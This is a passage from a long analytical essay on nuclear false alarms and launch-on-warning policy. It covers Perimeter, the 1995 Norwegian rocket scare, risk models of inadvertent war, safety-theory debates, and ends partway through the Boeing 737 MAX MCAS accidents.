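The locks mattered whichever policy was in force. Robert Bykov, a retired colonel who worked on Russian command systems until 1991, told Hoffman that missile silos or regiments had occasionally reported that they were in "combat mode". He said the main system could still prevent an accidental launch.

### Perimeter and its crew

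Leaders who wait for the first explosions may die in them. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to deal with that possibility. Its rockets would relay launch orders, bypassing every headquarters between the leadership and the silos. In a radio broadcast, Raz (2009) dated the system to 1984.

Perimeter could not act on a warning alone. The leadership first had to issue the preliminary command. The reserve command post then had to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that it had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. The National Security Archive notes that even then, the crew in its bunker had to launch the rockets.

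Perimeter is therefore accurately described as "semi-automatic". Equipment would help determine whether the conditions were met and would carry the order to the silos, but people had to act in between. Blair (1993), by contrast, wrote of Russia's "automatic launching", and Perimeter's nickname, Dead Hand, suggests a machine that operates without people.

Soviet officials discussed a mode in which the reserve post might launch without a human decision. They considered switching it on in a "threatening period" and telling the enemy they had done so, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. Not enough leaders supported the idea, and Podvig concludes from the same documents that the system never operated this way.

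We do not know how much freedom the crew had. Officers ordered to launch whenever a list of conditions is met may have little to decide. SAC's duty officer was also a human in the loop in June 1980, and he alerted the bombers while the sensor display in front of him was empty.

The conditions may also be less independent than they look, because a single network fault can both cut communications and create false reports of explosions. If Chiles is right, something similar happened to the American Bomb Alarm System in the 1965 blackout. Perimeter would still have needed the preliminary command, so an ordinary peacetime fault should not have been enough. But a network failure would have been much more dangerous if a false warning had already persuaded the leaders to issue that command.

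Perimeter could also make a hasty launch less likely. Leaders who trusted it could issue the preliminary command and wait, knowing that retaliation did not depend on their own survival. But the system transfers the launch decision to a few officers who have lost contact with everyone who might correct them.

### A research rocket and a presidential suitcase

On 25 January 1995 a Norwegian-American team launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed steeply towards the Arctic to an altitude of about 1,500 kilometres and passed through the field of view of a Russian radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola Peninsula.

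Norway had sent a notice on 21 December, giving a launch window from 15 January to 10 February, but it did not reach the radar crews. Norway had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, but this one was larger than any of them. It also came from a worrying direction. Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, told PBS Frontline's *Russian Roulette* that Russia always took an unidentified launch from the Norwegian or Barents Sea seriously, because American Trident submarines sometimes patrolled there.

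The radar was working properly and had detected a real rocket, although the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* calls the episode a "major malfunction" of the warning system. The operators lacked a document identifying the rocket. A second sensor would not have made up for this, because an infrared satellite watching that area should also have detected the rocket's motor.

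Hoffman's account of what happened next relies heavily on Nikolai Devyanin, chief designer of the Cheget terminal, the "nuclear suitcase". Devyanin said the radar operators feared a reprimand for sending a false alarm but also remembered Mathias Rust, a young German who had flown a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square in 1987. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A duty general then passed the alert upwards because he preferred a false alarm to being blamed for a disaster.

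This is plausible because each person could pass the problem to someone more senior at little personal risk, while anyone who stopped the alert would be responsible if the attack was real. An alarm can rise far up such a chain without anyone becoming more certain that it is true.

According to Devyanin, the alert then activated all three suitcases, held by President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his for the first time. The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile* reported that he told a journalist he had been linked to his generals instantly and that "we tracked the path of this rocket from beginning to end."

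There are good reasons to doubt him. Podvig found that no disinterested, knowledgeable source had confirmed that the suitcases were active that day. Some evidence, including a letter from Blair, suggests that Yeltsin saw a demonstration of the terminal the day after the launch. Russia's ambassador in Oslo had already called the incident a misunderstanding. A news agency initially reported that Russia had shot the rocket down, but Russia had no missile defences in the region, and the agency withdrew the story about an hour later.

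Yeltsin also had something to gain from the story. His army was doing badly in Chechnya, and he suggested that someone had launched the rocket to test Russia because the media kept calling its army weak. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) raises the possibility that the forces that ran the warning system wanted to prove their value and avoid a takeover by the missile forces. These motives do not show that the story is false, but they are a reason not to rely on Yeltsin's account alone.

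Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, also wrote that the alert reached Yeltsin but reportedly not the crews at missile bases. Blair told Hoffman that a signal went out to increase the forces' readiness. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of" alert. The safest conclusion is that the alarm reached a command centre in Moscow and may or may not have reached the president.

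Podvig found no account suggesting that anyone issued the preliminary command. In 2013, Joseph Cirincione, an American writer on nuclear policy, said he believed that senior officers had advised Yeltsin to launch, but there seems to be no first-hand testimony for this. Blair (1997) published a timeline that ended with a Russian launch order, but he clearly marked its later minutes as fictional.

Podvig gave the incident 3 out of 10 for danger, while Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig's rating is easier to defend, especially for a single rocket that was soon heading away from Russia. But it depends on Russia still following the Soviet rule of waiting for explosions before launching, at a time when its armed forces were in disorder. In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, Blair accepted that Soviet command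 systems often had better safety features than American ones, but worried that the Soviet designers had not planned for coups, secession or unpaid officers.

### What the United States, Russia and China say now

The United States keeps the option to launch under attack. According to the National Security Archive, this option has been part of US strategy since the late 1970s, and successive administrations have kept it despite criticism from insiders. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government said it could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces could survive a first strike and retaliate.

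A president whose submarines would survive an attack can wait, and so is under less pressure to believe a warning than one who must launch quickly or lose the ability to retaliate. But even a government that doesn't rely on launching on warning needs missiles that crews can fire within minutes, an attack plan that is ready to use, and officers who have practised asking for a decision if it wants to keep the option open. With these in place, a president could still launch on a false warning in the five to ten minutes available.

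The American president can order a launch alone. The Soviet leader almost certainly could not, because the system's designers deliberately prevented it. Requiring several people to agree is an imperfect safeguard, since they may all be looking at the same false data, but it gives someone a chance to object.

Russia has moved closer to launch on warning, at least in public. Its 2020 doctrine listed "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Russia extended this condition to cover a massive launch of aircraft and other "air and space attack means". The text does not explicitly require the attack to be nuclear.

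Podvig agrees that this language allows a launch based only on warning data, and that Russia is technically able to carry one out. He doubts that the language describes a settled plan. An attacker who fears a launch on warning may hesitate, so Russia could benefit from the statement without intending to act on it. The geography that made launch on warning so risky for the Soviet Union also has not changed.

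Russia's satellites provide no obvious reason for greater confidence, since the Russian Nuclear Forces Project reported in 2025 that the warning system seemed to be down to three, from four in January 2024. The addition of aircraft and cruise missiles also gives analysts more to misread. A large air raid takes longer to arrive than a ballistic missile, which leaves more time to assess it, but its targets and weapons may be much harder to identify.

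China also appears to be moving towards launch on warning, although it has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first and traditionally kept most warheads separate from its missiles in peacetime. In recent years the Pentagon's annual reports on China's military have described work towards an "early warning counterstrike", which amounts to launch on warning, and have linked it to new missile silos, radars and infrared satellites.

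These American assessments of a secretive programme are probably better evidence of what China is building than of how its leaders would respond to a warning. If China adopts the posture, it will have to learn the faults of a fairly new warning system while depending on it, a situation the Soviet Union largely avoided in 1983. A launch on a false warning would also break China's promise of no first use, even if everyone involved believed they were retaliating.

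### Would removing the option make war less likely?

Critics of launch on warning usually begin with how little time it leaves for a decision. Blair argued that once launch under attack became part of American war planning, it weakened older safeguards, such as the need to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, thinks the danger justifies scrapping land-based missiles altogether, since these are the missiles a president might feel pressured to launch before they are destroyed.

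The argument is weak in assuming that a leader would give the order. Vladimir Dvorkin, then head of a Russian military research institute, told Hoffman in 1998 that no leader would launch because of one missile, and that "civilized leaders" might be unable to decide to launch even after a signal of a massive attack. He could be right. But if Gates's account is accurate, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back and was a minute away from calling Carter. We cannot know what Carter would have done, and it seems unwise to base a safety system on a guess about how a frightened person will behave.

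Dvorkin himself considered that guess insufficient. In *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), he urged the Russian and American presidents to abandon launch on warning together and to stop holding exercises based on it. Ending the exercises matters because officers under pressure are likely to do what they have practised.

Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists in 2015, Wright tried to argue against launch on warning without debating how likely a mistaken launch was. He counted about 1,500 American warheads on land-based and submarine-launched missiles. If a Russian attack destroyed all 450 land-based missiles, roughly 1,050 warheads would remain on submarines. He thought it absurd that Russia would fear 1,500 warheads but not 1,050. If the option to launch on warning adds nothing to deterrence, even a tiny risk of a mistaken launch is reason enough to give it up.

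If a launch on a false warning and a deliberate first strike are about equally bad, the option to launch on warning is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the yearly chance of a first strike by more than the yearly chance that keeping it leads to a launch on a false warning. Wright's argument works if removing the option would not make a first strike more likely, while defenders tend to treat the chance of a launch on a false warning as zero. If both risks are small but positive, someone has to estimate them, and RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

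Wright's weakest premise is therefore that *d* is exactly zero. This depends on the submarines staying hidden, orders reaching them after an attack on Washington, and Russia believing both. These assumptions seem reasonable, but they may not hold for every future technology. Khromov, who preferred retaliation after an attack, still thought the added possibility of an earlier launch made an aggressor less sure of success.

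### The case for leaving it alone

Peter Huessy, a defence consultant who supports land-based missiles, thinks critics have greatly exaggerated the danger. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, he relies on Hart and Goldwater's finding that no missile attack conference had ever met. He adds that nobody he has spoken to in nearly 40 years of nuclear seminars knows of a conference in which a president had to consider using a nuclear weapon. He also says that two kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, and that the United States would ride out almost any attack before retaliating.

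The record up to 1980 supports much of this. But Huessy goes too far when he writes that no "threat conference" has ever met, if he means a threat assessment conference. The Pentagon opened one in November 1979 and another on 3 June 1980. For the decades since, he relies on unnamed people, and secret alarms might not come up at a seminar.

His point about two sensors is weaker because false data can also enter the warning system after the sensors. That happened in June 1980, and SAC still sent its crews to their aircraft. The Norwegian rocket presents a different problem, since two sensors can agree about a missile without showing a president why someone launched it.

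Defenders also say that the option deters a first strike, because an attacker cannot expect to catch the missiles in their silos. There is some truth in this, but the argument relies on a weak premise, that the possible launch of land-based missiles would deter an attacker whom hundreds of submarine warheads would not. That might be true of an attacker who thought he could find the submarines or cut their communications. Protecting the submarines and their communications would then be the better remedy, and it would also give the president more time.

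A more difficult objection is that if both countries take their missiles off alert, each may rush to put them back on alert when tension rises, and the country that finishes first may be tempted to strike. Even preparations meant only for defence could look threatening. Obama promised as a candidate to take missiles off high alert, but he kept them there in his 2010 review, and officials often gave this danger as a reason.

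Wright replies that governments should remove their plans for launching on warning, not just lengthen the launch process. Without those plans, nobody would need to rush the missiles back to readiness. That would prevent a race if leaders kept to it during a crisis. But a president can restore a plan much faster than an engineer can reinstall a missing part, and the other side cannot see which plans are in place. A physical change is easier to verify, but it also makes a race possible.

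Partial cuts to the number of warheads on high alert may do little to prevent an accidental launch. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, concluded that a reduction to about 500 on each side would not lower the risk, because Russian forces would remain about as vulnerable to a first strike and Russian leaders would be under the same pressure to launch. The remaining missiles would still be enough to start a catastrophe.

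The old Soviet arrangement may be a better model than either extreme. Its missiles were ready in their silos, but no launch order could reach them until the leadership issued the preliminary command. Restoring readiness did not require crews to move warheads by road, where enemy satellites could see them. However, a safeguard that leaders can remove in minutes delays a launch by only minutes, and only if they do not treat removing it as a formality.

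### Waiting for an explosion

Kimball proposes that all nuclear-armed states rule out using nuclear weapons until they have confirmed nuclear use on their own soil. Khromov described a similar rule. Kimball's rule would have prevented a launch in response to the Moon, the dead telephone lines, the test data, the failed chip, the sunlight and the Norwegian rocket, however convincing they looked. Only false reports of explosions, like those Chiles describes from 1965, could meet its condition.

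The drawback is that the first explosion may be in the capital. A government that adopts the rule needs a way to retaliate without its leaders, or its enemy may think that killing them will prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for this purpose. The United States, according to Blair, gave military commanders advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He traced such arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed in 1993 that they were still in effect.

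Either arrangement leaves the decision to people who may have very little information. They could wait hours or days before acting, if their orders allowed it and their command posts survived, while a president who launches on warning has only a few minutes to decide.

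## Do the false alarms that ended safely show that the safeguards work?

No known false alarm has led anyone to launch a nuclear missile. Officials have often treated this as evidence that the safeguards work, while critics think it owes a good deal to luck. Which view is right depends partly on how many false alarms there were and how convincing each should have been to a careful officer. It also depends on which safeguards were tested, because most of the alarms ended long before they reached anyone who could order a launch.

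### How often the system was wrong

The best public counts come from Hart and Goldwater. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences and 147 on possible threats to North America, but only four threat assessment conferences. A falling rocket body, NORAD's own test data, four real Soviet missiles and the failed chip each prompted one. None of the alarms led to a missile attack conference, the call that brings in the president.

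All the routine conferences began with a sensor pickup or a change to the sensors. Faults in computers and communications equipment were a separate problem, and nobody kept records of them before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen thought these faults produced a false message two or three times a year. The command posts had counted thousands of harmless sensor pickups, but could only roughly guess how often the kind of error that sent bomber crews to their aircraft occurred.

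*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, contains a longer run of figures, with NORAD's totals for seven years.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
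| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Conferences on possible threats rose nearly sixfold. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors that operators had to keep calibrating, more Soviet missile tests, and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs for convening a conference. If that is right, the increase is not a sign that the system was getting worse.

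The zeros after 1980 are just as hard to interpret. According to Marsh, NORAD's commander had changed his practice by 1985. If the sensor site did not confirm a warning, he would probably stop the process and look for a fault at NORAD instead of calling a threat assessment conference. The change was sensible, but it means a fault like the one in June 1980 could have recurred without adding to the last column.

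No comparable figures seem to exist for later years. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler wrote in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013) that NORAD had chosen not to release false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. According to the National Security Archive, Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not triggered alert measures. So anyone estimating the present risk has to start with seven years of data from more than four decades ago.

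### What one display should make an officer believe

An officer may be right to doubt even a very good sensor, because real attacks are so much rarer than faults. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows by how much:

odds of attack after a report = odds before it × (chance of the report if there is an attack ÷ chance of the report if there is none).

Suppose that the chance of a mass attack on a given day is one in a million, that the system would display a real one 99 percent of the time, and that it displays a false one three times a year. These numbers are invented, although false mass raids did appear on American screens three times in 1980. The chance of a false display on a given day is then 3/365, or about 0.0082. When a mass raid appears, the odds that it is real are

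(0.000001 × 0.99) ÷ 0.0082 ≈ 0.00012,

or about 1 to 8,300.

Suppose that an independent second sensor also detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm only one time in a thousand. If it agrees with the display, the odds of an attack rise by a factor of 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. The chance of an attack is then about 11 percent, so the warning would still be false nearly nine times in ten.

In a crisis, the officer might reasonably start from a one in a thousand chance of an attack per day. Over the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis, that adds up to 1.3 percent, which many people would consider too low. Even from there, the same two reports would raise the officer's estimate to about 99 percent.

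| What the officer sees | Chance of attack in calm times | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One display shows a mass raid | about 1 in 8,300 | about 11% |
| An independent sensor agrees | about 11% | about 99% |
| A second display, fed by the same processor, agrees | about 1 in 8,300 | about 11% |
| An independent sensor shows nothing | about 1 in 830,000 | about 1 in 830 |

A second display fed by the same processor gives an officer no further evidence that a raid is real, because both screens will show the raid whether it is real or the result of a processor error. The false data of November 1979 reached several command posts this way.

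A little dependence weakens the second sensor's evidence almost as much. Suppose one false display in a hundred comes from a fault that also corrupts the second sensor's report. The chance that the second sensor wrongly agrees then rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, so in calm times the chance of an attack when both sensors report one is about 1 percent instead of 11. An officer who believed the sensors were fully independent would overestimate the danger tenfold.

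The last row of the table is close to what SAC's duty officer faced in June 1980, when NORAD's display showed missiles and the direct sensor displays showed none. On these numbers, the chance of an attack was about one in 830,000. Sending crews to start their engines is a small step, but at those odds it would be justified only if being unprepared for a real attack were judged vastly worse than a needless alert.

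The calculation also shows why crises are dangerous. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in their *Appendix and Supplement*, quote Blair on how NORAD took political tension into account. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and a positive indication from any two was enough for a "high-confidence" assessment. One faulty sensor could therefore be enough during a crisis. In the example above, positive indications from two sensors in calm times, or from one sensor in a crisis, leave the chance of an attack at about 11 percent, so a warning assessed as "high-confidence" would probably be false.

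Blair also wrote that NORAD worried about saboteurs and was prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. A dead telephone line, like the one in 1961, would then have carried the same weight as a detected missile.

Attacks are more likely in a crisis, so it is right to take the crisis into account. But false alarms may be more likely too, because both sides are moving forces and using equipment in unfamiliar ways. If false alarms of a mass raid became ten times as frequent in a crisis, the chance that there was no attack when two sensors agreed would be about 8 percent instead of 1 percent.

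### From false alarms to the risk of war

Several researchers have used false-alarm rates to try to estimate the yearly probability of inadvertent nuclear war, in which a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches nuclear weapons in response.

Marsh defined launch on warning as a policy under which a president could act on a warning from one kind of sensor. She counted six threat assessment conferences in six years as false alarms, or one a year, so the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as a year. She stressed that a year was a lower bound, because a false alarm would have to last long enough to convince a president who had been told that confidence in it was low.

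Under launch under attack, both kinds of sensor had to give a false alarm at once, agree roughly on the launch and impact points, and overlap for at least three minutes so that a launch order could go out. Marsh assumed that the alarms arrived independently at a combined rate of one a year. If a false ICBM alarm lasts 30 minutes, the next one must begin within 27 minutes to overlap by three. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of this is

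27 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 0.000051,

which gives an expected wait of about 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles she used nine minutes and got about 58,400 years.

These long waits depend almost entirely on the assumption that the two kinds of sensor produce false alarms independently. If one false alarm in a hundred affected both kinds, the expected wait would fall from 19,467 years to about a hundred. Marsh's count of false alarms is also doubtful. She wrote that in every case the sensor site had no indication of a launch, but Hart and Goldwater attribute one of the six conferences to real Soviet missiles and another to a radar that reported a launch after tracking a rocket body.

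Barrett and colleagues built a more detailed model in the form of a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the events that could cause it. Some events must happen together, so the model multiplies their probabilities. Others are alternative routes to the disaster, so it adds their rates:

yearly rate of war = Σ (rate of each type of false alarm × chance that each later safeguard fails).

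They gave each input a range rather than a single value, drew values from those ranges 10,000 times, and looked at the spread of the results. They did this once assuming that leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and once assuming that leaders would believe one only during a US-Russian crisis.

| Yearly chance of inadvertent war | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
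|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 percent interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The intervals are very wide. In the crisis-only version, the upper bound is 5,000 times the lower bound. At the upper bound, a war would be likely within a generation, while at the lower bound, the risk would be low enough that people could reasonably focus on other problems.

Decision time strongly affects the results. The model assumes that in a crisis, an ordinary display conference becomes dangerous if the staff cannot resolve it before the launch deadline. If resolving a false alarm takes *y* minutes on average and the leaders have *w* minutes, the chance that it is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−*w*/*y*). In the paper's central values for the United States in a crisis, *y* is 3.5 minutes and *w* is about 20 minutes for an apparent ICBM attack, which gives a chance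 of 0.3 percent. For an apparent submarine attack, *w* is 3.25 minutes, and the chance rises to about 40 percent. The model is therefore also sensitive to the proportion of false alarms that look like submarine launches.

The weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch after receiving a serious false warning. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every value from zero to one as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. For calm periods, they counted one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which did not lead to a launch and lowered the average to one in three. For a crisis, they found no cases, so the average stayed at one in two. Most people would probably guess lower, at least for calm periods, but nobody has data to show that they would be right.

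Oddly, under this method, simply having less evidence about a safeguard raises the estimated chance that it will fail. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin's nuclear suitcase was active in 1995. If he is right, the model loses its only case, and the assumed chance of a launch rises from one in three to one in two. Similarly, halving the number of false alarms does not halve the modelled risk, because fewer harmless alarms also mean less evidence that staff can stop one before it reaches the president.

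Other assumptions are questionable. The model treats the Soviet and Russian warning systems as equivalent to the American one, although the Soviet system needed a preliminary command before anyone could launch. It also draws the yearly number of threat assessment conferences at random from the 1977 to 1983 figures, as though the zeros after 1980 were unrelated to NORAD's new practice.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They thought that some of their inputs were probably too high but that the model might still underestimate total risk because it left out many ways things could go wrong. They advised readers to rely more on ranges and trends than on specific values.

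The comparisons between policies are probably more useful than the totals. In the version of the model where a launch is possible at any time, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. If both keep their forces off alert half the time, it falls to 0.5 percent. Keeping submarines farther away would plausibly reduce the risk even if the model's numbers are wrong, because longer flight times give staff more time to find a mistake.

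The engineer Martin Hellman had earlier estimated the yearly risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1 percent. This is close to Barrett and colleagues' median for inadvertent war alone, but the agreement does little to confirm either estimate, because the two measure different things and Barrett and colleagues borrowed Hellman's estimate of how often crises occur.

### Did people catch the errors?

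Officials in 1980 argued more simply that machines made mistakes and people corrected them. In a memo to Carter that Time later quoted, Brown accepted that the automated equipment might produce misleading indications "from time to time" but saw "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken based on ambiguous computer information". Secretary of State Edmund Muskie gave the Soviet ambassador a similar assurance about human judgement.

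Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had recognised the false data and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Good evidence supports this, since officers at every command post recognised the data as false within minutes.

"No chance" is a much stronger claim than this evidence supports, and Brown may not have been that confident. According to a headline in the National Security Archive's 2020 collection, he also told Carter after the three incidents of May and June, "I Consider the Situation To Be Very Serious".

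The best-known theoretical objection comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so fast that people have little time to intervene. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

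Perrow and Sagan also warned that adding safety devices can make a system less safe, since each device is one more part that can interact with the others. The chip failure is an example, because the filler messages that carried the false missile counts were a safety check on the lines.

According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan thought defence officials were reluctant to learn from the false alarms because they blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape instead of the design of the command system. He also argued that the same errors could have turned out worse if, for example, they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

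The American and Soviet warning systems could also have set each other off. Journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own screens and respond to it. An unnamed defence official could offer no assurance, saying, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". An earlier mathematical model by Bereanu treated the two countries' warning and launch systems as one automatic loop. Marsh rightly objected that people stood between warning and launch on each side. But the other side's preparations would have frightened those people, so the two systems could still have formed a loop through human reactions.

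Some of the best evidence for Sagan's view of organisations comes from Hart and Goldwater, who argued the other side. They found that the Air Force had split management of missile warning among four commands. A typical upgrade took five to seven years, and the computers were usually out of date before they went into service, partly because NORAD had to buy them under the same rules as military payroll computers. The senators saw no sign that the divided management had caused the June alarms. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, the Comptroller General's audit that Congress received in 1981, was harsher, blaming poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to NORAD's needs.

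High reliability theorists answer Perrow by pointing to organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, electric power companies and US Navy aircraft carriers. They found leaders who put safety first, constant training, and people who checked each other's work. Authority also moved to whoever could see the problem. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can halt operations if something looks wrong.

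NORAD had some of these strengths. Its staff held thousands of conferences a year, and according to Marsh they followed the procedure for real Soviet test launches even when they knew from intelligence that the launches were coming. The command posts had layered checks, including the direct sensor displays that exposed the false data in 1979 and 1980. NORAD also learned something from the false alarms. It had launched fighters in November 1979 but did not do so in June 1980, and after the June alarms it changed the filler message and got its separate test computer.

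But it learned late. NORAD had wanted the test computer before the November alarm, and it took a public embarrassment to get it.

The carrier comparison is also weaker for the final decision than for the early steps. A deck crew handles thousands of landings and soon learns of its mistakes. NORAD's duty officers had something like that experience with false alarms. No president has had it, and an exercise cannot reproduce the belief that millions of people are about to die. High reliability theory therefore explains fairly well why most false alarms ended quickly, but it offers much less reassurance about an alarm that reaches the president.

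Staff who deal with 255 possible threats in a year, all of them harmless, learn to expect a harmless explanation. That habit protects against a mistaken launch, but it could delay recognition of a real attack. If commanders respond by telling staff to take every warning seriously, they weaken that protection.

### What an uneventful record can prove

If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, statisticians can calculate the highest probability that is still reasonably consistent with the record. At 95 percent confidence, it is

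*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Barrett and colleagues applied this to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, assuming that the warning systems and procedures stayed much the same, and got about 8 percent a year. So 37 years without an inadvertent war are evidence against a yearly risk of 10 percent, but they do little to distinguish a risk of 1 percent from one of 0.01 percent.

Counting alarms instead of years gives more trials, but the answer then depends on which alarms count. Here is the same formula applied to NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983:

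| What counts as a trial | Trials without a launch | Highest chance of a launch per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on a possible threat | 999 | 0.3% |
| Threat assessment conference | 6 | 39% |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | no limit |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because even 999 safe endings would not rule out a 0.3 percent chance of launch per conference. At the 1983 rate of 255 conferences a year, that would mean a launch about every 16 months. Nobody believes the risk was that high, because of what we know about the steps between a conference and a launch. But the safeguards closest to a launch have had the fewest tests, because the earlier ones usually worked.

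The conditions also varied little. All six threat assessment conferences took place outside a direct US-Soviet military confrontation, when the United States had no particular reason to expect an attack. We would learn little from six more like them about how the same people would have behaved during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

How each alarm ended is more informative than the number of alarms. In 1980 officers could dismiss the false missiles because engineers had given them sensor data that did not pass through the faulty machine. This counts in favour of the safeguards, because the same check would probably work again, even in a crisis. In 1960 NORAD's staff took some comfort from Khrushchev's presence in New York, and in 1983 Petrov was helped by a false attack of only five missiles, but neither circumstance can be relied on next time.

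The public knows mainly about the false alarms that leaked or that governments later declassified, and we cannot tell whether the others were milder. Survivorship also biases the record. If a false alarm had caused an all-out war, there might be nobody left to study it, so historians will tend to find a past in which the safeguards held, whether they were strong or weak. This bias is probably modest, because many people would survive most nuclear wars and know roughly what had happened, but it is another reason to look at how each alarm was stopped instead of counting the years without a nuclear war.

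## What has happened when machines acted on bad sensor data by themselves?

In each of the nuclear false alarms from 1960 to 1995, a person had to act before anything irreversible could happen. Designers of aircraft and air defence systems sometimes let software act first and people intervene afterwards, because a wing can stall or a missile can land before anyone has worked out what is happening. Software in the Boeing 737 MAX, the Airbus A330 and the Patriot missile battery has acted on bad data in this way, and each time people died or were seriously injured.

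### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has a vane on each side of its nose to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to improve the MAX's handling at high angles of attack in manual flight with the flaps up. When the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

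The US aviation regulator (FAA, 2021) singled out two safety problems with this design. MCAS used only one of the two sensors, and it could reset and repeat its command. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But about five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS started again if the reading was still too high. With a broken sensor, each correction by the pilot therefore led to another push downwards. Repeating the command may have seemed reasonable for an aircraft that really was close to a stall.

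On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement was off by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not reveal it. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew used the cut-out switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They flew on to Jakarta and landed safely. They reported several faults but did not mention that they had used the switches or that the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, had run for the whole flight.

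A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning. The control column began to shake as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. The flight manual and the crew's training had not mentioned MCAS. An alert that the two sensors disagreed might have helped, but this aircraft did not have the alert, which had been a purchase option, according to Aviation Today (2020). The pilots began the checklist for conflicting airspeeds while dealing with many calls from air traffic control, and they did not recognise that the stabiliser was moving by itself. The aircraft crashed about twelve minutes after take-off, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), and all 189 people on board died.

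The Denpasar crew had therefore stopped a fault that another crew did not stop in the same aircraft less than a day later. Their fault report left out the most useful thing they had learned, which was that the cut-out switches worked. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. They considered Boeing the catalyst but thought the accident would not have happened without the other factors.

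### Ethiopian 302, second by second

The next accident was Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Pilots had a better chance of knowing about MCAS by then. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, says Boeing had sent information about it to every MAX operator four months earlier. The times below come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). On the stabiliser's scale, 4 is neutral and 0 is fully nose down.

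| Time (UTC) | Sensor and software | Pilots | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left sensor starts to fail and soon reads 74.5°, while the right reads about 15° | Captain lowers the nose | 5.6 |
| 05:40:00 | Flaps reach the up position, and MCAS trims nose down for 9 seconds | Captain pulls with a force of about 90 lb | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | | Captain trims nose up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
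| 05:40:22 | MCAS trims nose down for 7 seconds | Captain trims nose up for 9 seconds, from 05:40:28 | 2.3 |
| About 05:40:38 | | Crew use the cut-out switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends another command, with no effect | | 2.3 |
| 05:41:56 | | First officer says manual trim is not working | 2.3 |
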